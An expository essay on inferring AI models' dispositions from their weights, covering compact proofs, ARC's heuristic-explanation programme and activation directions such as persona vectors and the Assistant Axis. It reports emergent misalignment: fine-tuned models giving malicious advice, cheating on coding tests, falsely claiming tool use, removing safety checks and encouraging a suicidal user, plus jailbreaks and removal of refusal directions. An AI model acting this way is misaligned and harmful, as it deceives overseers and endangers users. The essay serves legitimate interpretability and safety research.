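Verifiers that use even less computation consider numbers two at a time and take the worst case for each part of the network separately. But two worst cases may be impossible together. Suppose one part of the network adds 10 points to the right answer's score when the largest number is 40 and nothing when it is 50, while another part adds nothing at 40 and 10 points at 50. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives zero. Gross and colleagues reduced this underestimate by moving one part's average contribution for each number into the other part before taking the minimums. The correction doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

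| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Two numbers at a time, with the correction | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Two numbers at a time, without it | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Two numbers at a time, with simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with the last two columns rounded to powers of two. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than testing every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Beyond that, even small reductions in operations lower the guaranteed accuracy a lot. The team tried 102 strategies, and the worst guaranteed correct answers on only 0.0003 per cent of sequences, or about 57.

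The last column measures how much of the network's behaviour the proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network completely if the structure the proof assumes were exactly right. Testing every sequence assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof leaves roughly as many numbers as three 64-by-64 tables hold. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers to look up, which is some evidence that they contain more understanding. But even 2¹² numbers, or 4,096, is about half the number of weights, so the explanation is not tiny compared with the network, although it is tiny compared with a list of the network's responses.

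The guarantee also depended on how closely the explanation matched the network. Among proofs that replaced the attention scores with their strongest pattern and took the same amount of computation, the guarantee tended to be better for networks in which that pattern was more dominant.

A guarantee of 95.31 per cent leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified, although the average network fails on only about 13,000. Such a guarantee may be enough for a claim about how often a disposition appears, but to prove that a network *never* does something, a verifier has to certify every case.

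### Errors that grow on paper

Gross and colleagues identify one main obstacle to extending the method. Each simplification introduces a small error, and when nobody knows how the errors combine, a proof has to assume the worst case. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum will typically be about 0.1, but if their signs are unknown, a proof has to allow for a sum of 1.

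The effect was severe even in a network with one layer. The attention table is a product of four smaller tables of weights. Replacing the product with its strongest pattern caused little error. But when the team simplified each of the four tables separately, which would have taken less computation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless. The team suspects there is often no short explanation, at least for humans, of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

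In 2024 a team that included Gross and Louis Jaburi extended the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs to check. Their verifier ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier papers, turned into proofs in the same way, gave no useful guarantee. Attempting the proofs showed that these explanations, though plausible, had left out something the networks relied on.

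In the same year, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied the MLP in networks that do modular addition by the wave-based method. The MLP is a transformer block that the largest-number networks lack, and it usually takes the most computation to verify. They found that each of its neurons works like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. This let them compute a bound on the whole block's output in time proportional to its number of weights.

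All these networks are very small, and their tasks have exact answers that a program can check. It is harder to define what counts as declining to help with fraud, and harder still to prove that a model does it.

### Networks that have no short proof

Better explanations would not remove all of the difficulty. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks built from ReLUs is NP-complete. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A typical verification question is whether any input in some range pushes an output above a threshold. If the answer is yes, a single example proves it, and a computer can check the example quickly, so the question is in the class NP. It is also among the hardest in that class, which means that a quick method for every network would give a quick method for every problem in NP, and few computer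 scientists think that possible. One source of the difficulty is the number of combinations of units that pass numbers on and units that block them. The network is simple to analyse once we know the combination, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ of them.

A claim that no input makes a network cross the threshold is harder to certify, because no single example can establish it. Such claims belong to the class coNP, which contains the negations of the claims in NP, and most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, some networks never cross the threshold but have no short proof of this, meaning a proof whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. In that case, a fact about every input can be true and fixed by the weights without having a short proof.

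Finding the explanation can also be hard. Circuits are the parts of a network that account for a given behaviour, and Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of the search for them are NP-hard or worse. Several remain hard for shallow networks or when an approximate answer would be enough. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's weights can also fix behaviours that no one could feasibly detect by inspecting the weights.

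These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every possible network, but not one that works for most networks that people actually train. Proofs of worst-case hardness usually build a network that encodes a difficult puzzle, which ordinary training isn't designed to do. Programs for other NP-complete problems routinely solve large cases from industry. The cubic proof also quickly settles one case of a question that has no quick answer in general.

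A problem that is hard in the worst case can also be hard in typical cases, and the errors that undermined the shorter proofs arose in networks trained in the ordinary way on a trivial task. Someone who wanted to conceal a disposition would also look for the hard cases that ordinary training is unlikely to reach by accident, so an inspector who doesn't know where a model came from can't assume that it is typical.

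### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

One response is to ask for less than a proof. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, funded the work on compact proofs but considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run. According to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between a network's parts, and proving that something has no structure is notoriously difficult. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although hardly any mathematician doubts it.

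The Center proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. If no pattern is known in the digits of π, the best guess is that a tenth of them are zeros. The same assumption gives a best guess of about 0.1 for the size of the sum of the 100 small errors. New evidence can overturn such guesses, so the Center hopes to make its conclusions reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. It tried a heuristic explanation on the networks that find the largest number. The explanation roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst. The results were much closer to the true accuracy but lost the proof's guarantee of not being too high.

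Without that guarantee, some other standard has to separate good explanations from bad ones. The Center's proposal is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to chance:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it.

One example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Two halves, each built from AND, OR and NOT gates, take the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations. An explanation's length increases by one bit for each two-way choice in the design that it has to point out.

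| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 answers has a one-half chance of being "true", so each "true" carries one bit of information. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, which reduces this to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, per answer. The complete pattern shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other. Since "A or not A" is always true, this leaves zero bits per answer.

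The table also shows why finding explanations can be hard. Describing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the next step depends on that description. The Center hopes to search for explanations by making many small improvements, and such a search could stall at the NOT gates.

The sum has the same form as the length of Voita and Titov's message, which described a probe and then corrected its predictions. If a network has memorised a list of answers, that list may be the explanation with the lowest total surprise, and the Center would accept it as good enough. A good explanation in this sense is therefore not always evidence of a compact basis.

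### Whether every surprising property has a reason

Heuristic explanations are useful only if surprising behaviour has a reason that someone could write down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

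A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs. Such a circuit, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. We would then expect about 2ⁿ such cases, and the chance of none would be roughly e to the power −2ⁿ, which is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

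Some circuits do have the property, for plain reasons. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind, and that a computer could check it. More exactly, it asserts that there is a fast verification algorithm V, which reads a circuit and a proposed explanation π, such that

- for every circuit with property P, there is a reasonably short π that makes V accept;
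- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

The 99 per cent figure allows V to wrongly accept some circuits, provided that they are rare among random ones. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, π would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP. The Center believes this allowance is enough to make the conjecture true, and has said that it might change direction if someone refuted it. The conjecture also requires only that π exist, not that anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

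Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards extending the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. The conjecture requires objects that behave like random functions, because otherwise the rare property wouldn't be surprising. They found that whether a network with random weights behaves this way depends on its activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its input. If the average of this function over bell-curve inputs is zero, very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs; otherwise, the outputs stay correlated.

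If two inputs are uncorrelated, their correlation after one layer is the square of the activation function's average output divided by the average of its squared output. For ReLU this is 0.32, and further layers push it towards 1, so a deep ReLU network treats different inputs more and more alike. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output makes its average zero, and correlations between inputs then shrink towards zero from layer to layer.

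Dunbar and Aaronson replace circuits with networks of this kind and propose a new rare property, that a given set of inputs never makes all the outputs negative at once. They regard the conjecture as a test of interpretability in general. If it is true, rare behaviours leave detectable structure, but if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect some inside our models. Their result doesn't favour either answer. It covers only random weights and, for most activation functions, requires a width that grows exponentially with depth.

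### Explanations that only an algorithm can use

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has pursued a more practical goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The goal is to estimate how often a model does something, such as cause a catastrophe, more accurately than by running the model on random inputs. Sampling is almost useless for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce the catastrophe once, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results.

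In general, the Center conjectures that knowledge of a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network whose input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The quantity to estimate is the average output over all x, for a given c. An estimator G receives the weights θ, an explanation π, the context and an error tolerance ε. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has a π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that on average over random contexts

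(G(θ, π, c, ε) − average of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × variance of M_θ(c, x).

This is the expected error from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, and G may take only about as long as those runs. The context prevents π from simply containing the answer, because π is too short to hold the answers for every possible context.

The estimator also has to be mechanistic, a term that the Center hasn't managed to define formally. Roughly, G's estimates must not rely on unchecked inputs resembling checked ones. Suppose G has no useful explanation of the network and starts with an estimate of zero for the average output, and a hundred checked inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. G has to return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because it has no information about the network that connects those hundred cases with the rest. If a model behaved well in every test, such an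 estimator would not raise its estimate of how well the model behaves in untested cases.

This closely fits the proportion analysis of dispositions, on which a disposition's strength is a weighted average over cases, the kind of quantity G is meant to estimate. The description *run the network on every input*, which made every disposition look compact, doesn't qualify here because it would take far too long.

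The Center doesn't expect people to understand the explanation π, which may be as large as the network and just as unintelligible. An algorithm would take π as input and return a number. Most interpretability research aims at a partial understanding that people can share, but the Center wants a complete explanation, even if nobody understands it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

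If the Center succeeded, an algorithm that has π could read a disposition that a person looking at the same file could not. The disposition might also have no compact basis that would satisfy Evans or Davies, since an explanation the size of the network may contain many separate causes. The person would have an estimate of how often the model does something, but would have to trust the mathematics behind the estimator and would not know why the model does it.

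An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so another version of the principle adds that an algorithm can build π while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives another reason to watch training, which is that structure no one could recover from the finished weights may still be visible as training adds it. Under this approach, an inspector who receives only the finished model is at a serious disadvantage.

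### What the Center had achieved by 2026

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights over random inputs, without running the networks. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer. It summarises each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Keeping more cumulants takes longer but gives a better estimate if the network is wide enough.

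Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the best version beats sampling by a factor that grows with the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this version sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events, estimating probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent with about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Most sets of 5,695 samples would contain no such event.

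The algorithm is weaker on deep networks. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling at the same width. The algorithm also often takes longer to run, because the team has not optimised the software.

The more serious limit is that all of this depends on random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm keeps the low-order cumulants and drops the rest, which is safe when the weights haven't been selected. Training can make a few particular high-order cumulants very important, and the algorithm would need π to identify them. Because π was empty in these experiments, they show that averages can be predictable in a network with no learned structure, but they don't yet test the claim that matters for dispositions.

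David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its plans, thinks the missing step may be impossible. One of his objections is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the text did so because of American history. An explanation of the network therefore has to include such regularities as assumptions. But it is then unclear what would rule out also assuming that "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which is what an inspector wants explained.

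He also worried that rewarding deeper explanations could make a search waste effort. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding a connection between them. The search might then use all its resources rediscovering gravity, which the model never used, before it reached anything relevant to deception. The behaviour of a model that runs code or searches the web also depends partly on things outside its weights, so it is unclear what a full explanation of its success would have to include.

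The Center had changed its answer by 2026. It now holds that everything has an explanation within a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent. It allows unexplained facts only about data from the outside world, and prefers simpler ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up very little of a model, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a sensible search would not accept it without an explanation. The Center has also dropped the idea of dividing limited effort among the things to be explained. It wants one explanation of everything the network has learned, about as large as the network, and leaves unstructured detail to the estimator's computation.

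This answers Matolcsi's first worry better than his others. It gives the Center a fair test, because a failure on a chess program couldn't be blamed on American history. But it also makes the task bigger, and the Center hasn't yet passed the test on a small scale. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that the Center's researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding and using structure, and calls continued failure on toy examples a huge red flag.

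In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the Center's executive director says it is very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but less than 50 per cent likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network. The director gives the Center's most ambitious goals about a 10 per cent chance of success before AI systems overtake its researchers, and sees a good chance that, if the approach is going to fail, this will become clear within six to twelve months. For now, nobody can work out from GPT-5.6's weights what share of simple mathematics problems it solves, though anyone can measure this by testing it.

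## Traits that correspond to a direction in a model's activations

Most researchers who study the character of language models look for a direction in the activations, a fixed vector along which a trait seems to vary, and then test whether it controls the trait. This gives them much less than a proof or a complete explanation. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported such a direction for refusal in thirteen open chat models. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too.

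A direction takes only a few thousand numbers to write down. If a model's refusals to write forged invoices, fake charity appeals and phishing emails all depend on one direction, they have a common cause that is easy to describe. Researchers have since made similar claims about much broader traits, including flattery, malice and the standard helpful assistant's manner.

### How to find a direction

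Let h be the running total that a model's layers build up for each token, a list of several thousand numbers. Suppose a researcher wants to find the direction for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. She writes some instructions that bring it out ("agree with whatever the user says") and some that suppress it ("be candid, even if it disappoints"), and asks the model the same questions under both. Another model discards any answers that don't follow the instructions. She then records h at one layer for the remaining answers and subtracts one average from the other:

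v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | no trait)

For example, suppose h had only two numbers. Two flattering answers give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with a mean of (5, 2), and two candid answers give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). The difference is v = (3, 0). The second number varies from answer to answer, perhaps with the subject, but this variation cancels out in the means. Anything that regularly accompanies flattery, such as exclamation marks, would also become part of v.

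After scaling a trait's direction v to length 1, a researcher can use it to measure, add or remove the trait. The dot product h·v, which multiplies the activations h by v entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far the activations lie along v. Adding a multiple of v to h while the model writes is called steering. Replacing h with h − (h·v)v removes the part of the activations that lies along v.

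In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues applied this approach to traits that they described in words, including sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make up facts. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that these vectors can detect changes in character after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that fine-tuning is less likely to change the weights in a way that produces the trait.

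To map many characters with this method, Lu and colleagues asked three open models, of 27 to 70 billion weights, to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They averaged the activations over the answers that fitted a role to get a vector for that role. The vectors differed mainly in how much the role resembled the model's usual manner. Lu and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors for the roles that a model had fully adopted and subtracted the result from the model's average activations when it answered as itself. They call the difference the Assistant Axis.

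It is also possible to find directions without collecting examples of a trait. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in its vocabulary, they calculated which small change to h would most raise the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. The calculation uses

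J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h_final is the running total after the last layer, at the same position or a later one, and the average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying J by the weights that turn h_final into scores gives one vector per token, which the paper calls a J-lens vector. Because of the averaging, the vector for "spider" marks a concept that the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to.

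Finding a vector shows little on its own, because any two sets of answers, even sets divided at random, will have slightly different average activations. For a direction to count as a common cause of a trait, adding it should produce the trait, removing it should abolish the trait, and neither change should affect unrelated behaviour. These results should also hold in situations unlike those the researchers used to find the direction. Reading the trait from the activations with a probe isn't enough to pass any of these tests.

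### Narrow training with broad effects

The main reason to take seriously the idea that a trait as broad as malice has one cause inside a model is an unexpected result from 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes it together with later experiments. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. As they expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model never did. For the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

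Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. A model they trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming malicious in general, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests. They suggest that the effect depends on the intention the training examples seem to reveal.

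Evans expected abilities with a common cause to be gained and lost together. By that standard, emergent misalignment is evidence of a common cause. If each of a model's responses had a separate cause, training it to write flawed code would not change its advice about money.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by giving it higher scores for wrong answers, and it too became broadly malicious. A score carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that the training drew on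 a representation of bad character that the model already had.

### Adding a direction

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for that representation by taking a misaligned model's average activations when it gave malicious answers and subtracting its average activations when it gave acceptable ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding the resulting vector to the original model's activations made it misaligned.

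Wang and colleagues searched for directions with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, drawn here from a stock of 2.1 million. They measured how active each direction was before and after the harmful fine-tuning and picked out about 1,000 whose activity had increased. They then added each of these to the activations of the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that made it most malicious, limiting the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent. The direction with the largest effect, which they call the toxic persona, is active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters.

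Wang and colleagues tested what the directions do, so this is better evidence than the automated descriptions that Heap and colleagues found to score about as well on random networks. But anyone who tries a thousand directions and keeps the ten with the largest effect is bound to find some effect.

Steering along the Assistant Axis changes a model's apparent identity. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3, one of the three models they tested, to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It replied that it was a language model from Alibaba, but when they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. At extreme steering strengths, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style whatever role they were given.

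So the axis passes the test of adding for ceasing to be the usual assistant, but not for becoming harmful. Steering away from the Assistant only slightly increased the success of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but models gave more harmful answers when they played the demon.

### Removing it

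Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding it. A model may have many mechanisms that can produce malicious answers, and adding the direction may show only that it triggers one of them. If removing the direction stops the answers, the model was relying on it.

Soligo and colleagues derived their vector from one model and removed it from many different misaligned models. According to Wang and colleagues, this made the models more aligned, which is a weaker result than eliminating the trait. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues suppressed malicious answers by subtracting a multiple of the toxic persona vector. But subtraction can go beyond removing a direction and push the activations the opposite way. A strong enough push might also suppress malice that comes from somewhere else, just as packing stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

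Lu and colleagues tried a gentler intervention, called activation capping, which changes h only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and points towards the Assistant, and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 5. If h·v is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises h·v to 5. The researchers applied the formula at several layers of two of the models and tested it on jailbreaks that ask a model to play someone who would help with a crime. Without the formula, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 88 per cent of the time across the three models. The formula reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Even starting from 65 per cent, that reduction would leave about a quarter of the answers harmful, so the models must have other ways to produce them.

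Gurnee and colleagues come closest to a clean test, though they tested single concepts rather than traits. They found a vector for each concept by subtracting averages, and split it into a combination of a few J-lens vectors and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another along each part separately. In one experiment, the model had to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and name it. In another, it answered questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

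| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five candidates | Answer changed to match the new middle step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept's vector made from J-lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The remainder made up about 93 per cent of the variance in a concept's vector in the naming task and 85 to 90 per cent in the other task. Its small effect arose mostly because later layers rebuilt the J-lens part from it. When Gurnee and colleagues held the J-lens part at its original values, the 5 per cent figure fell to zero and the 28 per cent figure fell to 6 per cent. Most of a difference of means may therefore have little to do with the behaviour it seems to control, and the same may be true of vectors for sycophancy or malice.

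### What else changes

Damaging a model's abilities in general could also stop it from giving malicious advice, so an intervention on a trait has to leave other abilities intact. Lu and colleagues tested the capped models on general knowledge, arithmetic, following instructions and emotional intelligence, and found no loss of performance overall. This result is encouraging but a little optimistic, because they used scores on these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds.

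Steering with the directions in Wang and colleagues' study has larger side effects, making up to one answer in ten incoherent. This is acceptable for finding causes, but few developers would accept it in a product. Side effects also make the result harder to interpret, because a slightly incoherent model may give bad advice for that reason alone. For example, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that people had written, the model gave malicious answers only when many of its answers were also incoherent.

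J-lens vectors have unusually specific effects. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations during the question that followed. The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, though it had previously named Gabriel García Márquez. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that when researchers blocked this whole set of representations, the model still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

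The model had information about the language in at least two forms, and the form it used to answer questions didn't control what it wrote when it continued a text. A trait could be split in the same way. Suppose a model weighs unusual requests for help with fraud using concepts it could name, but refuses common ones automatically. Changing the nameable concept of fraud might alter its answers to the unusual requests but not the common ones. An inspector who tested only the unusual requests would overestimate how much of the trait that concept explains.

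### Situations unlike the original ones

Most of these directions came from short prompts that openly asked for a trait or were likely to reveal it. An inspector wants to know whether the directions also apply where nobody has asked for the trait.

The toxic persona direction does well on this test in one respect, because its activity perfectly separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the others across all the subjects on which Wang and colleagues had trained them. The direction was already more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although those models gave no malicious answers to the test questions. Malicious answers appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75 per cent for code.

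They found a similar rise in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It also scored zero for malice, but on other tests it was more likely to claim it had used tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks. The rise was a useful warning, but the direction didn't explain everything the model did. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it sabotage safety checks more often but didn't increase its false claims about tools. Those depended more on a different direction, which is active on conversations where one character lies to another.

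The Assistant Axis also applies outside the role-playing prompts that produced it. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They drifted when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their consciousness, even though nobody had asked them to play a role. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 drifted until it encouraged a user who was considering suicide, and capping prevented this.

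A model's position on the axis is only a moderate guide to harm, however. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues measured the position during a harmless first exchange and then asked a harmful question. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models near the Assistant end almost always gave harmless answers, while models far from it could give either kind.

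Whether a model shows a trait can depend on details that ought not to matter, such as the format of a question. Betley and colleagues trained models to continue lists of numbers, using lists from a model they had told to be evil, which often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained models gave malicious answers most often when a question had the same format as the training examples. Asking the insecure-code model to reply in the form of code had a similar effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment varies between questions. They could partly predict which questions would draw worse answers from the activations each question produced before the harmful training. Describing malice only as a single direction doesn't explain why some questions bring it out and others don't.

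Steering can fail on new inputs too. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a steering vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, and that on some inputs it moved the model in the direction opposite to the one intended. Many vectors still worked after reasonable changes to the prompt, but some did not. As with usable information, the average can be good even when some individual cases fail.

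A direction may also fail to transfer to another model. It made sense for Wang and colleagues to look for the same vector in each of their misaligned models because all of them descended from GPT-4o or models like it. The numbers in h have no fixed meaning across models with different origins. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that two models' mechanisms can be "the same" in several ways, such as by doing the same job, appearing at the same stage of training, or sitting in the same place. He studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in small models of four sizes, with nine random starts for each size. The heads appeared at similar stages of training, after about two billion tokens, but in less consistent places. An inspector who has found a refusal direction in one model therefore has reason to look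 for a counterpart in another, but has to find it afresh and repeat the tests.

### Traits that split

Experiments on GPT-4o suggest that a single word such as "malice" covers several dispositions. When Wang and colleagues compared the effects of their ten directions, the toxic persona direction produced more recommendations to break the law but not more factual errors. A direction for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. The effects of fine-tuning also depended on the data. Models fine-tuned on absurdly bad advice gave more satirical answers and had more activity along a direction for sarcasm in fiction, while models fine-tuned on subtly bad advice had more activity along a direction for understatement. No misaligned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effects of any single direction.

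Soligo and colleagues found one vector for misalignment in general, but the same method also gave them separate vectors for specific kinds of misalignment. Even refusal, which had seemed the simplest trait, may be more complicated. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that each controlled refusal, some of which worked independently of one another.

The ten directions may be parts of one larger cause, since they resemble one another more than randomly chosen directions do. Some of the division could also come from the sparse autoencoder, which may split one concept into several directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this among the method's known failures, along with directions that change when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start. The number of directions is therefore a poor measure of the number of causes. Testing which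 responses change together when someone intervenes is more informative, and on that evidence GPT-4o's misalignment has several overlapping causes, one of which is much stronger than the others.

A short list of causes could still be compact. Ten directions take up ten times as much space as one, which is still tiny compared with a list of responses. But an inspector who has found one direction doesn't know how many remain.

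### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Even when a direction passes every test, a different one might have passed too. Lu and colleagues, for example, calculated the Assistant Axis both as the difference of means and as the main line along which the role vectors varied. At the middle layer, the similarity of the two vectors was at least 0.71, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The vectors could therefore be as much as about 45 degrees apart, yet interventions along them were about equally effective. Either vector is good enough for controlling the model, but the experiments don't show which one is the model's representation of the Assistant.

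In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks to compute simple logical functions, so that they could search through all the candidate explanations. They found that many different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour alone, and that a single part could have more than one interpretation. They also found different algorithms that each matched the network's internal states, even when the researchers altered those states. All these explanations met the standards researchers normally apply, but some were incompatible with one another.

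In the same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues examined the rules for matching an algorithm to a network. A researcher pairs each step of the algorithm with a function of the network's activations, then checks whether changing one has the same effect as changing the other. Sutter's team proved that if these functions can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild assumptions any network can be matched with any algorithm. In an experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to models with random weights, which could not do the task.

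Directions are still meaningful despite their result, because a direction is one of the simplest functions of the activations. In terms of usable information, limiting a probe to directions keeps it from doing computation that the model hasn't done. But this limit also assumes that models represent traits as directions. Lu and colleagues think this assumption is "likely flawed" for the Assistant, parts of which may not correspond to any direction.

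Having several good explanations is a problem only when they agree on every test but disagree on other cases that matter. Suppose one direction is active whenever a model detects dishonest people, and another whenever it detects requests for money under false pretences. Either might explain every refusal in a set of 100 fraud requests. But they would lead to different predictions about an honest charity worker who unknowingly forwards a swindler's appeal, so an inspector would have to test such a case to choose between them.

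### From a direction to the weights

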